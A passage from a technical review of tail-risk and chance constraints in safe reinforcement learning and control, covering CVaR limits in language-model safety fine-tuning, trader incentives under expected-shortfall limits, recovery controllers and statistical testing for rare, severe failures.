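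The comparison with WCSAC can't show what CVaR contributes, because both methods used it with the same ε. In a more relevant test, Keswani and colleagues trained their own method with ε at 20%, 50%, 75% and 100%, where 100% gives the ordinary expected cost. Smaller values led to lower average costs with similar returns. But a smaller ε makes the constraint stricter at the same limit, so an expected-cost constraint with a lower limit might have done as well.

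In a driving simulator with random traffic, each collision or departure from the road carried a penalty of 1, and the limit on the average penalty over the worst half of runs was 0.1. If a run has at most one such event, this is the same as a 5% limit on the probability of an accident, however bad the accident is. No method met the limit, although the new method had the lowest average penalty.

### Tail limits in language-model fine-tuning

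Recent work applies similar constraints to language models, where a "run" is a response to a prompt and the cost is a measure of harm. The usual baseline is Safe RLHF, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer while limiting the expected value of a learned harm score. That average can stay within the limit even if a few responses are harmful.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the harm scores of the trained model with those of a reference model, quantile by quantile. If Q_ref(q) and Q(q) are the two models' q-quantiles, the constraint is

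∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The weight w sets how much each quantile counts. Putting all the weight on the upper tail gives a CVaR version, and concentrating it near a single quantile gives a VaR version, which is close to a chance constraint. The integral counts improvements and ignores quantiles that worsen, so it does not guarantee a lower CVaR. If four fifths of the tail improves by 15 points and the worst fifth worsens by 100, the integral is 12, which satisfies κ = 10, but CVaR rises by 8. The paper states its guarantee only for cases where no quantile worsens, or with a correction for those that do.

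The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about harmful and helpful responses. The CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time according to the learned harm score, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Its average harm in the tail was lower than under Safe RLHF, so the loophole caused no problem here. Its average harm over all responses was slightly higher, so the constraint appears to have shifted training effort from ordinary responses to the worst ones. It was also less helpful than the Safe RLHF model.

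The VaR version did worse on the same test. Only 88% of its responses were safe, and its average harm score lost about half of Safe RLHF's improvement over the reference model, while the CVaR version lost less than a tenth. This is one of the few direct comparisons between limiting a quantile and limiting the average beyond it, but the evidence is weak. The test used three seeds, which differed widely for the VaR version, and Chittepu and colleagues do not report that version's tail average. On HarmBench, a set of prompts unlike those in training, another language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between seeds. The VaR version was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF in 39.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 31.8%.

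In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) set out to impose a chance constraint but in effect impose a CVaR limit. They want to fine-tune a model on a new task without making its responses to harmful requests less safe. For each of 5,000 safe example responses, they measure how much fine-tuning reduces the response's log-probability. Their intended constraint is that at most 5% of these losses exceed 0.1. A loss of 0.1 makes a response about 10% less likely.

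To make this differentiable, they replace the indicator with the ramp max(1 + βz, 0), where z is the loss minus 0.1. This is the ramp from the derivation above with s = 1/β, so any model that satisfies the constraint also keeps the average of its worst 5% of losses at or below 0.1. They set β = 10, so the ramp starts where a response begins to lose probability. The constraint then limits the average loss to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is a linearly weighted chance constraint.

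Before each training step, the program checks whether the planned change would move the model towards violating the constraint too fast, and if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three open models and three tasks, using 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful. After Qwen-3.5-4B was fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics with the method, it gave harmful responses to 36% of harmful requests, compared with 35% before fine-tuning and 64% after fine-tuning without the method. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 27% with the method and to 63% without it.

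The tail results are less uniform. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the harm rate stayed at its earlier level in all three tasks, but the 90th percentile of the harm score rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. With only three seeds, the rise could be due to chance. Also, the harm score is a classifier's confidence that a response is harmful, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more severe harm. The seven competing defences did not include the same method with a limit on the average loss instead, so it is unclear how much the tail constraint itself contributed.

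Other work on language models puts CVaR into the objective, which trains the model to improve its worst responses but sets no limit on them. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the idea.

### How cautious a CVaR limit is

Engineers who only want to limit frequency object that CVaR wastes performance. How much it wastes depends on the tail. Keswani and colleagues derive a bound for tails that follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes in which a parameter ν sets how slowly large values become rare. With ε as the share of runs in the tail, a policy that satisfies the CVaR limit exceeds it with probability at most ε(1 − ν)^(1/ν), or ε/e when ν is zero. For a policy that just meets a limit of zero at ε = 5%, this gives:

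| Tail of the margin | Violation probability |
| --- | --- |
| normal (for comparison) | 2.0% |
| exponential (ν = 0) | 1.8% |
| heavy (ν = 0.5) | 1.25% |
| very heavy (ν = 0.9) | 0.4% |

With a normal tail, the policy exceeds the limit two fifths as often as permitted, and less than a tenth as often when the tail is very heavy. When the furnace temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, its mean has to stay 8.3 degrees below the limit instead of 6.6.

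A designer can recover some of the loss by averaging over a larger tail. If the margin is normal, a CVaR limit of zero at ε = 12.5% allows violations in about 5% of runs. The ε that gives a 5% violation rate depends on the shape of the tail, and for an exponential tail it is 13.6%. Assuming the wrong shape can push the violation rate above 5%, so the designer has to check that rate separately.

Whether the caution a CVaR limit adds is wasted depends on the kind of failure. Brudermüller and colleagues plan for a robot arm that crosses a conveyor belt while a box moves along it unpredictably. They want fast motions and consider violations undesirable but not catastrophic, so they keep the chance constraint. This is reasonable if bumping the box does about the same small damage however the arm hits it. When larger violations do more damage, the caution is useful, because a CVaR limit is strictest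 where the tail is heaviest, which is where rare violations are largest.

### Few samples in the tail

The smaller ε is, the less data there is to estimate the average of the worst ε of outcomes. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a network's predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR estimate is off by at most δ/√ε. If δ is 1 unit of cost, the bound is 1.4 at ε = 50%, 4.5 at 5% and 32 at 0.1%.

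They note that a designer could lower the limit by δ/√ε to compensate, but they don't do so in their experiments because δ is unknown and the network's training loss was small. A small training loss is poor evidence that the network predicts the tail accurately. The loss compares the network's predictions with targets computed partly from its own predictions one step later, so it can be small even when both the predictions and the targets leave out a rare catastrophe.

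Optimisation makes the problem worse because, as Brudermüller and colleagues observed, planners that rely on a small sample tend to choose plans that look safe in the sample but break the true constraint. They correct for this by requiring a lower violation rate in the sample than the constraint permits. A CVaR estimate needs a similar correction, and a larger one when the tail is heavy, because a single missing extreme can change the average a lot. Enlarging ε makes the estimate more reliable but moves the constraint towards the ordinary average. The Safe Langevin experiments go as far as averaging over the worst 50% of outcomes.

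### The dependence on the starting time

The same plan can meet a CVaR limit at one time and violate it at another. Suppose an alarm sounds halfway through 5% of furnace runs, and only those runs overshoot. Nine out of ten of them overshoot by 5 degrees, and the tenth by 55. At the start, the worst 5% of runs are the alarm runs, and their average overshoot is 10 degrees, so the plan meets a limit of 10. But an operator who recalculates after the alarm finds that the worst 5% of possible continuations overshoot by 55 degrees, and rejects the plan.

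Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a general problem with risk limits on a final outcome. The best strategy calculated later may contradict the one calculated earlier, so it is unclear which one a trader will follow. A controller's designer can settle this by having the program choose t once, at the start, and keep it. For a fixed t, minimising E[max(C − t, 0)] is an ordinary expected-cost problem, provided the policy can observe the cost accumulated so far. Dynamic programming then works, and its later decisions agree with its earlier ones. In the example, the controller would carry on after the alarm as planned, because the limit covers the average over all runs from the start.

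Many learning programs mix costs measured from the start of a run with costs measured from each later state. In the Safe Langevin method, the multiplier depends on the total costs of whole runs, but the policy update penalises the worst half of the remaining costs from each state the policy visits. A policy trained this way need not be the best one for the constraint measured from the start. The mismatch may make the policy more careful in dangerous states, which a designer might welcome, but the paper does not test this.

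### Agents that seek tail risk

The most serious objection to a limit on expected shortfall (CVaR) is that it may not restrain traders who care little about the size of extreme losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that the limit does not change the best expected utility such a trader can approach.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The trader's dislike of losses must grow more slowly than the losses, for example like their square root, or stop growing because the worst that can happen to the trader is losing a job. The market must be complete, meaning that the trader can buy any pattern of payoffs in any quantity at a fixed price. State prices must have no upper bound, so that money in the worst markets is arbitrarily expensive. The probability model must be continuous, so that the trader can make a loss as rare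 as desired. Finally, the only risk limit must be on the final payoff.

The proof uses a position like the one described earlier: a fixed gain, except for one large loss with a small probability α. Suppose the gain is 1 and the average payoff in the worst 5% of outcomes must be at least zero. The loss can then be as large as (5% − α)/α, because the gains in the rest of the tail offset it, just as D's cool runs offset its 30-degree overshoots:

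| Probability of the loss | Permitted loss | Expected square root of the loss | Expected square of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 49 | 0.007 | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 499 | 0.0022 | 25 |
| 0.001% | 4,999 | 0.0007 | 250 |

If a trader's aversion to a loss grows only as the square root of its size, the position becomes more attractive to them as the loss becomes larger and rarer. The position also pays for itself, because promising to pay out in the worst markets brings in income, much like selling insurance against them. That income grows without bound as α shrinks, and the trader can use it to buy an even larger gain.

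Under these assumptions, averaging only the losses, without the offsetting gains, does not fix the limit. With a positive limit d, the permitted loss is 5% · d/α. As α shrinks, this loss still grows, and so does the income from promising it. A limit on the present value of losses, like the one Basak and Shapiro propose, would cap that income directly.

Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, drop the assumption of a complete market. They show that the limit fails exactly when the market offers a position that costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and might make a gain. Because doubling a position doubles its CVaR, the trader can enlarge such a position indefinitely without its measured risk rising above zero.

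Whether one exists depends on the market. With normally distributed assets and a 1% tail, one exists only if the expected excess return is at least 2.67 times the standard deviation, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less. With options on the S&P 500, the answer depended heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible heavy-tailed models, expected-shortfall limits failed even for very small tails.

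Armstrong and Brigo's remedy resembles a convex weighted chance constraint. The risk manager limits the expected value of a function that grows faster than the loss, such as its square. In the last column of the table, this expected square grows about tenfold each time the loss becomes ten times larger and ten times rarer, so the position soon breaks the limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in markets with finitely many assets and no risk-free profit, such a limit restrains even a trader with limited liability.

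A controller can easily satisfy the assumption about preferences. If its reward leaves out the damage from a failure, it is as indifferent to the size of a loss as a trader who can walk away. The other assumptions fit machines less well, because a furnace's overshoot is bounded and nobody pays its controller in advance to take on a large loss. If the overshoot can never exceed 60 degrees, a CVaR limit of 2.5 degrees on the excess at ε = 5% allows at most about 0.2% of runs to reach that maximum, even if reaching it increases the controller's reward. The 5% chance constraint would allow 24 times as many.

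## Changing the objective and planning for what follows a violation

A designer may have to keep the chance constraint, for instance because a regulator has set a failure probability. The designer can still change the objective that the controller minimises and what the controller does after it breaks the limit.

### Counting only the cost of safe runs

In the unicycle simulation, the standard policy saved battery charge by often staying near the start. In the same 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues remove this gain by changing which runs count. Each complete run h gets a weight a(h) between 0 and 1, which enters both the objective and the constraint:

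minimise E[a(h) · cost(h)] subject to E[a(h) · 1{h is safe}] ≥ 1 − ε.

The optimiser chooses the weights together with the policy. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary problem. An unsafe run contributes nothing to the constraint, so the optimiser gives it a weight of 0, which removes its cost from the objective. A low-cost failure then no longer lowers the average. Schmid and colleagues argue that this suits many applications because, for example, it doesn't matter how much battery charge a quadcopter used before it crashed.

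In the earlier one-step example, an action with cost 0 always fails, an action with cost 1 ends safely half the time, and the required probability of ending safely is 0.25. If p is the probability of choosing the action with cost 1, the only optimum of the ordinary problem is p = 0.5.

In the altered problem, failed runs have a weight of 0 and safe runs have some weight a. A safe run has probability p/2 and a cost of 1, so the objective is a·p/2. The constraint requires this same quantity to be at least 0.25, so any policy and weight with a·p = 0.5 reach the minimum. One solution is the old policy, with p = 0.5 and a = 1. Another always takes the costly action, with p = 1 and a = 0.5, and is safe half the time. Deliberate failure is still allowed, but it no longer lowers the objective.

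The best weight for a run depends on whether the run was safe and on its total cost, so dynamic programming needs both in the state. An absorbing unsafe state, or the bit from the binary-state method, records whether the run was safe, and a new variable adds up the cost so far. After the last step, one more decision determines whether the run counts. Bisection on λ then works as before, but the new variable adds a lot of computation. For the unicycle, it multiplied the 2,500 grid positions by 225, and each value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds to solve.

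Schmid and colleagues also trained neural-network policies on the altered problem. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, and the policies did worse than dynamic programming in three of the four layouts. In the layout with the slit, the trained policy did not use the shortcut, and its successful runs had an average cost of 16.30 instead of 14.31.

### Why expensive safe runs must drop out too

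Fixing the weights in advance, at 1 for every safe run and 0 for every unsafe one, would be simpler, but the optimiser could then lower the objective by making the runs that add most to it unsafe. Suppose a delivery normally uses 10 units of charge, a headwind in 20% of runs raises this to 30, and at least 60% of runs must be safe. Completing every delivery gives an objective of 14. Crashing whenever there is a headwind lowers it to 8, and crashing in another 20% of runs lowers it to 6.

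If the optimiser can choose the weights, it gives the headwind runs a weight of 0, even when they are safe, and the others a weight of 0.75. The objective is again 6, but the robot can now complete every delivery. In general, the best rule drops any safe run whose cost exceeds a threshold that rises with λ. What happens in a dropped run affects neither the objective nor the constraint, so the policy can keep that run safe without raising the objective.

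As a result, policies with different levels of safety can be equally good. To pick the safest, Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation that holds the objective at its minimum and maximises safety. However, their formula maximises the weighted safety, E[a(h) · 1{h is safe}], which is 0.25 for every solution of the one-step example. To select the policy with 50% safety, a designer has to maximise the ordinary probability of a safe run while keeping the weighted constraint. This may rarely matter in practice. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in systems with more than a few steps, because noise gives almost any state some chance of leading to a safe run with a low objective value.

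### Failed runs under the new objective

In the furnace with heat surges, the policy that used the least cooling at ε = 5% left every 60-degree surge uncooled. Under this remedy, the new weights exclude the runs with 60-degree surges from the objective because those runs need the most cooling to stay safe. Cooling them fully then adds nothing to the objective, so the search for the safest policy selects full cooling, and no run exceeds the limit. However, actual cooling rises from 1.5 to 4.5 units per run, and the objective leaves out the extra 3.

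Now suppose the cooling system can remove at most 50 degrees. A 60-degree surge then breaks the limit whatever the controller does. Failed runs have no weight in either optimisation, so an overshoot of 10 degrees, with full cooling, scores the same as one of 60 degrees, with none. Neither optimisation therefore favours any cooling during such a surge. The remedy stops the controller from gaining by failing, but it doesn't limit how severe a failure can be.

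Giving failed runs a weight of 0 in the objective can also remove a restraint on how bad failures are, because the penalties in those runs no longer count. In the earlier furnace example, a penalty of 0.05 units per squared degree limited the overshoot to 10 degrees after a 60-degree surge.

### Penalties that continue after the first violation

Leaving failed runs out of the objective makes the most sense when the violation is irreversible, like a plane crash. After a reversible violation, such as an office getting too warm, the controller can still act, so the designer can limit severity both before and after it.

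One way is to keep charging for the violation as long as it lasts. The chance constraint stays, and the objective gains a penalty at every step:

minimise E[cost + ρ Σₖ max(gₖ, 0)] subject to P(g > 0) ≤ ε.

Here gₖ is the margin at step k, and ρ is the penalty for being one degree over the limit for one step. Without this penalty, the binary-state programme's values for runs that have already failed depend only on cost. Adding the penalty changes those values and requires no extra state variable.

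The furnace saved 1 unit of cooling per step by staying too hot after a violation. If it overshoots by 5 degrees, any ρ above 0.2 makes the penalty larger than that saving, so the controller does better by returning to the allowed range. The steered vehicles that left the forbidden area quickly under a per-step penalty are some evidence that this works, although that penalty depended on how many steps they spent in the area, not on how far inside it they were.

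The penalty fails when ρ is too small. At ρ = 0.1, the furnace would stay 5 degrees too hot, just as it would with no penalty. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) rejects such penalties for safety constraints because they compete with the other terms in the cost function. A designer can choose ρ from the damage per degree per step, but must also include every benefit a violation might bring. Otherwise, the optimiser may still find a benefit that exceeds the penalty.

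### Recovery controllers

A recovery controller puts returning to safety ahead of other goals, so the designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to penalize violations. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds one to a predictive safety filter. The filter takes an input proposed by another controller, such as a learned policy, and looks for a plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must also stay within the limits and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. If an unforeseen disturbance pushes the system outside the limits, no such plan exists and the filter can't supply an input. The same happens if a run starts outside the limits, as *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) points out.

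A simple repair is to let each predicted step exceed the limit by some amount. The program first minimises the total excess, then picks the input closest to the proposed one that keeps each step within its allowed excess. This always produces an input, but it might not bring the system back within the limit. Suppose the best plan overshoots by 2 degrees two steps ahead. One step later, the rest of that plan still has a total excess of 2 degrees, so the total is not guaranteed to fall.

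Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the limit stricter for each step further into the future. If the limit drops by 1 degree per step, the 2-degree overshoot counts as 4 degrees when it is two steps away and 3 degrees when one step away, so the total falls as the plan proceeds.

For plans too short to reach the final safe set, they also add to the total excess the value of a control barrier function at the end of the plan, multiplied by a large weight. This function is positive outside the set, and some available input can always reduce it.

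They prove that the system then converges to a safe set from any state in a bounded region around that set. The theorem does not bound how long the return takes or how large the violation becomes on the way. It also assumes that the model is correct during the recovery. The guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance pushes the system out of the region or if unforeseen disturbances keep arriving.

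*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) lets the designer set the speed of recovery directly. But its controller requires a known barrier function, and the actuators may be too weak to deliver the chosen speed.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses "recovery" for a policy that acts before a violation. One policy learns the task, and a neural network estimates the probability of a later violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over and steers towards lower risk. Both the network and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations.

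In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method. It was 3 times as high when a surgical robot had to avoid obstacles. In a block-lifting task, the competing methods that put a penalty in the objective were relatively sensitive to the size of the penalty, which illustrates how hard ρ can be to choose.

These experiments can't show whether the method makes violations less severe, because every run ended at the first violation and each violation counted as 1. In most tasks, the second policy was already in control when violations happened, so it sometimes took over too late or chose poorly. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing learning methods on driving tasks, lets runs continue after a violation but keeps the original formula for the risk estimate, which counts nothing after the first violation.

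### A hard limit outside the probabilistic one

Planning for recovery does not help when a failure is irreversible. The designer can instead set a hard limit that the system stays within under every expected disturbance, and apply the chance constraint to a milder threshold inside it. For example, a furnace might exceed its operating limit in 5% of runs, but never by more than 20 degrees. Setting separate probability limits for larger violations always leaves some runs in which the overshoot has no bound.

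*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to enforce a hard limit in linear systems with bounded disturbances. At each step, a chance-constrained planner proposes an input. The controller applies it only if a robust backup controller could keep the system within the hard limit indefinitely from every next state that the disturbance could produce. Otherwise, the backup controller chooses the input. The system therefore always has a safe way to continue, whatever ε the planner uses.

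They simulated 100 runs of 80 steps for each of three controllers. The planner allowed a violation probability of 20% at each predicted step.

| Controller | Average cost | Violations per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance-constrained planner alone | 880 | 0.89 |
| Planner with robust backup | 1,130 | 0 |
| Robust controller alone | 3,560 | 0 |

Adding the backup raised the cost by 28%, but the combined controller's cost was still less than a third of the robust controller's alone. The robust controller had to plan as if the limit were 1.72 instead of 2.8, using only about a tenth of the available input range. The combined controller faced these restrictions only when the backup took over.

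This test used the same value for the hard limit and the probabilistic limit, so it doesn't show how a hard limit set further out would perform. The safety proof should still hold in that case, because it depends on the backup controller and not on the planner's limit. But a backup controller designed for the outer limit could let the system cross the inner one, so the designer would have to check separately that this happens in at most a fraction ε of runs.

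The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. If the designer plans for surges of up to 60 degrees and one of 80 arrives, the furnace may reach a state from which the backup can't keep it within the limit. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that determining such bounds precisely is often impractical. A larger bound offers more protection, but it allows the planner to enter fewer states, and if the bound is too large, there may be no backup controller.

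### Minimising the violation probability before the cost

A chance-constrained planner's objective doesn't reward making a violation less likely than ε requires. A car overtaking a bicycle will therefore pass closer to save a little effort, even if slightly more distance would rule out a collision. The 2020 paper by Brüdigam and colleagues drops the fixed ε. At each step, its controller first finds the inputs that minimize the probability of a violation at the next step, then picks the one among them that minimizes the objective, taking the rest of the plan into account.

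If some inputs rule out a violation, the controller chooses among those; otherwise, it takes the input with the lowest violation probability. When the noise is symmetric and small deviations are more likely than large ones, this probability falls as the distance from the obstacle's expected position grows, so the controller can maximize that distance instead of calculating the probability.

The simulation tested the method on a car passing a bicycle. Three seconds into the run, the largest random movement the bicycle could make in one step rose from 0.15 to 0.9 metres. The car could not move away fast enough to rule out a collision, so the controller chose the input that took it as far away as possible. The car hit the bicycle in 144 of 2,000 simulated runs (7.2%), close to the calculated probability of 7.23%.

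Brüdigam and colleagues argue that neither a chance-constrained planner nor a robust planner designed for the smaller movements would have had a solution at that moment, but they did not simulate either one.

The car could not reduce the violation probability below 7.2% from where it was, but it would have been safer if it had kept more distance earlier. Because the method minimises this probability only one step ahead, the car can enter positions from which every input is risky. Minimising it over several steps would reduce this problem but make the controller more cautious. The car may also oscillate, retreating from an obstacle and then returning to its planned path. On a road too narrow for passing, the car would stay behind the bicycle.

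Even when the method works as intended, it can choose the more severe failure. Suppose one input leads to a collision at 60 km/h with probability 7%, and another leads to one at 5 km/h with probability 8%. The controller chooses the first because a collision is less likely, although the expected collision energy is 126 times as high. Brüdigam and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that severity also matters when a collision is unavoidable. If the first stage minimised expected damage instead of probability, the controller would choose the slower collision.

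## Testing a policy for rare and severe failures

Each of these remedies relies on a model, a bound on disturbances or an estimate of the tail, and any of them can be wrong. An assessor therefore has to measure how the finished policy fails. Geng and Xie suggest that Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the policy many times with random disturbances, may be the only general way to check a violation probability. The same runs can also show how severe the violations are. The assessor can proceed in this order:

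1. Fix the policy, the thresholds of interest and the number of runs before looking at any results. Use disturbances that played no part in training.
2. Let every run continue to its planned end, even after a violation, and record the signed margin and the action at each step.
3. For each run, calculate the largest excess, the number of steps over the limit, the total excess (the sum over all steps) and the time the policy took to return to safety.
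4. Report the share of runs with a violation and its confidence interval, the mean and largest excess among those runs, and the share of all runs that exceed each threshold.
5. Repeat the test on a policy trained without the constraint.
6. Look for failures too rare to appear in ordinary runs, and estimate their probability.
7. Examine the violating runs for signs that the policy exploits its allowance.

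### Depth, duration and recovery

A furnace that runs 10 degrees too hot for one step has a larger peak excess than one that runs 2 degrees too hot for 50 steps, but only a tenth of the total excess. Either could do more damage, so the assessor needs both the peak and the total. If the damage depends on something else, such as speed at impact, the assessor has to record that too.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) measure the duration of violations by the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps, divided by the length of the run. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden area for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They consider one long violation more harmful than a few brief ones. They designed the measure for training, but it works equally well for a finished policy.

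Stopping a run at the first violation hides how severe the failure could have become. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes methods that end a run once its cost passes the limit, so some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00, regardless of what the policy would have done next.

For systems that run continuously, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest violation rate in any window of 1,000 steps. This reveals clusters of violations that an average over the whole period would hide.

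### Rarer, deeper or both

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers that act on images and instructions, shows why frequency and severity need separate figures. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, its safety rate counts peaks of 201 and 500 newtons the same. The benchmark therefore adds an index that scores the worst violation in each run from 0 to 1. As with the power-grid averages, only the mean over unsafe runs measures severity separately from frequency. Because the index cannot exceed 1, the assessor should also report how often the force passes, say, 300 and 500 newtons.

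The comparison with an unconstrained policy needs all of these figures. Two earlier examples show how to read them:

| | Furnace with heat surges | Investor with a 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation frequency, without and with the constraint | 20% → 5% | 27.8% → 1% |
| Average excess among violations | 22.5 → 60 degrees | 0.18 → 0.55 |
| Severe threshold | more than 50 degrees over | wealth below 0.40 |
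| Share of all runs past that threshold | 5% → 5% | 0.46% → 1% |

In both cases, violations became rarer and the average violation became about three times as large. But severe outcomes became more common only for the investor. In the furnace, the average rose because the mild violations disappeared.

An assessor needs about 3,900 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.46% from a rate of 1% at the 5% significance level. Using the same disturbances for both policies usually reduces this number. To judge a training method and not just one policy, the assessor also has to train several policies with different random seeds, because extra runs of one policy give no information about how the method's next policy will perform.

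### How many runs a test needs

If a policy violates the limit in 1% of runs, a test of 1,000 runs contains about 10 violations. With exactly 10, the violation rate has a Wilson interval of 0.54% to 1.83%. This is a standard confidence interval for proportions, which SafeVLA-Bench also uses. The test then has only 10 values for estimating the average severity. If 90% of the policy's violations are 2 degrees and 10% are 40 degrees, the true average is 5.8 degrees, but there is a 35% chance that all 10 violations in the test are small and average 2 degrees.

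Rarer failures may not appear in a test of this size at all:

| Probability of the failure | Expected number in 1,000 runs | Chance that 1,000 runs contain none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 29,956 |

The last column also shows what we can conclude from a test with no violations. If 300 runs contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is about 1%, because a policy with a 1% violation rate would complete 300 runs without a violation only 4.9% of the time. When no violations occur, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that overshoots above 50 degrees happen in fewer than one run in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without one.

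Suppose the assessor accepts a policy only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is below ε. A policy that uses its whole allowance, with a true rate of exactly ε, will fail this test about 95% of the time, however many runs the test has. If ε is 5% and the true rate is 4%, the policy needs about 2,700 runs for an 80% chance of passing. The designer therefore has to train for a violation rate below ε.

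### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p is the true probability density of a disturbance and q the density used in the test, each run i gets the weight wᵢ = p(dᵢ)/q(dᵢ), where dᵢ is its disturbance. The estimate is

P(g > u) ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ · 1{gᵢ > u}.

Suppose a furnace's temperature is normally distributed with a mean 10 degrees below the limit and a standard deviation of 4 degrees. It overshoots by more than 6 degrees in about one run out of 32,000. If the assessor shifts the mean up by 16 degrees, about half of the simulated runs overshoot by that much. With 1,000 of these runs, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about 7 million runs for the same precision. The same runs also give the average excess.

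The method can be badly wrong if the assessor makes the wrong disturbances more common. If the policy's worst failures follow a broken sensor and the test only adds heat surges, most tests will contain no sensor failure, so the estimate will be too low and its calculated standard error will be misleadingly small. A partial safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from the true distribution and calculate the weights for the mixture, so that no weight exceeds 10. Long runs are harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step and can vary enormously.

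An assessor who doesn't know which disturbances are dangerous can search for them. An optimiser, or a second reinforcement-learning program, looks for the disturbances that produce the largest excess, within limits on how improbable they may be. The search shouldn't stop at the first violation, because the easiest one to find may be small. It produces examples of failures but doesn't estimate their probability, and finding none is weak evidence that none exist. The examples are still useful for choosing q for importance sampling, which can then estimate how often such failures happen.

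### Fitting a curve to the excesses

If the simulator is too slow, or the data come from a real system, the assessor may have to extrapolate from the violations in hand. The usual tool is the generalised Pareto distribution. For many distributions, the amount by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u approximately follows

P(g − u > y, given g > u) = (1 + νy/β)^(−1/ν).

The scale β sets the typical size, and the shape ν sets how slowly the probability falls as values get larger. At ν = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/β). If ν is negative, the excess over u cannot be larger than −β/ν, as when a furnace has limited fuel.

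The average excess over the threshold is β/(1 − ν) if ν is below 1. Over a higher threshold v, it is

(β + ν(v − u))/(1 − ν).

This is linear in v, so the assessor can choose u by plotting the average excess over each possible threshold and starting the fit where the plot becomes straight.

If ν is 1 or more, the average and CVaR are both infinite. The average of a finite sample is still finite, but it tends to keep growing as the assessor adds runs, so it depends more on the sample size than on the policy. The assessor should instead report the probability of exceeding a given threshold, which remains meaningful. A real furnace has some maximum temperature, so its true average is finite, but with such a tail that average depends mostly on the maximum.

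Suppose 100 out of 10,000 runs overshoot by more than 10 degrees, by a further 6.25 degrees on average, and the fit gives ν = 0.2. With 100 values, the standard error of ν is about 0.12, so 0 and 0.4 are both plausible. Keeping the average at 6.25 degrees, the three shapes give these probabilities:

| Shape ν | Overshoot above 40 degrees | Overshoot above 100 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 180 million |
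| 0.2 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 37,000 |

The estimates for overshoots of 40 degrees agree within a factor of about three. Those for 100 degrees differ by a factor of almost 5,000, so the data support no useful conclusion about overshoots that large.

Optimised policies can also violate the method's basic assumption that the tail continues smoothly. The investor's wealth never ends between 0.40 and 0.90. In the furnace with surges, the constrained policy has no violations between 0 and 60 degrees. An assessor who extrapolated from the near misses of such a policy would predict small violations and miss the large ones.

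### How reliable tail estimates are

Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, tested how accurately financial firms can estimate VaR and expected shortfall (CVaR) from samples of realistic size. They used the simplest method, which sorts past outcomes and reads off the quantile or averages the values beyond it. In 20 million simulated samples for each case, they divided each estimate by the true value. For ε = 1%, with their measure of tail thickness converted to ν, they found:

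| Observations | Shape ν | VaR: standard error | VaR: 99% of estimates | Expected shortfall: standard error | Expected shortfall: 99% of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.61 to 2.46 | 56% | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.72 to 1.70 | 22% | 0.61 to 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 15% | 0.74 to 1.51 | 31% | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 12,500 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.91 to 1.11 | 9% | 0.84 to 1.31 |

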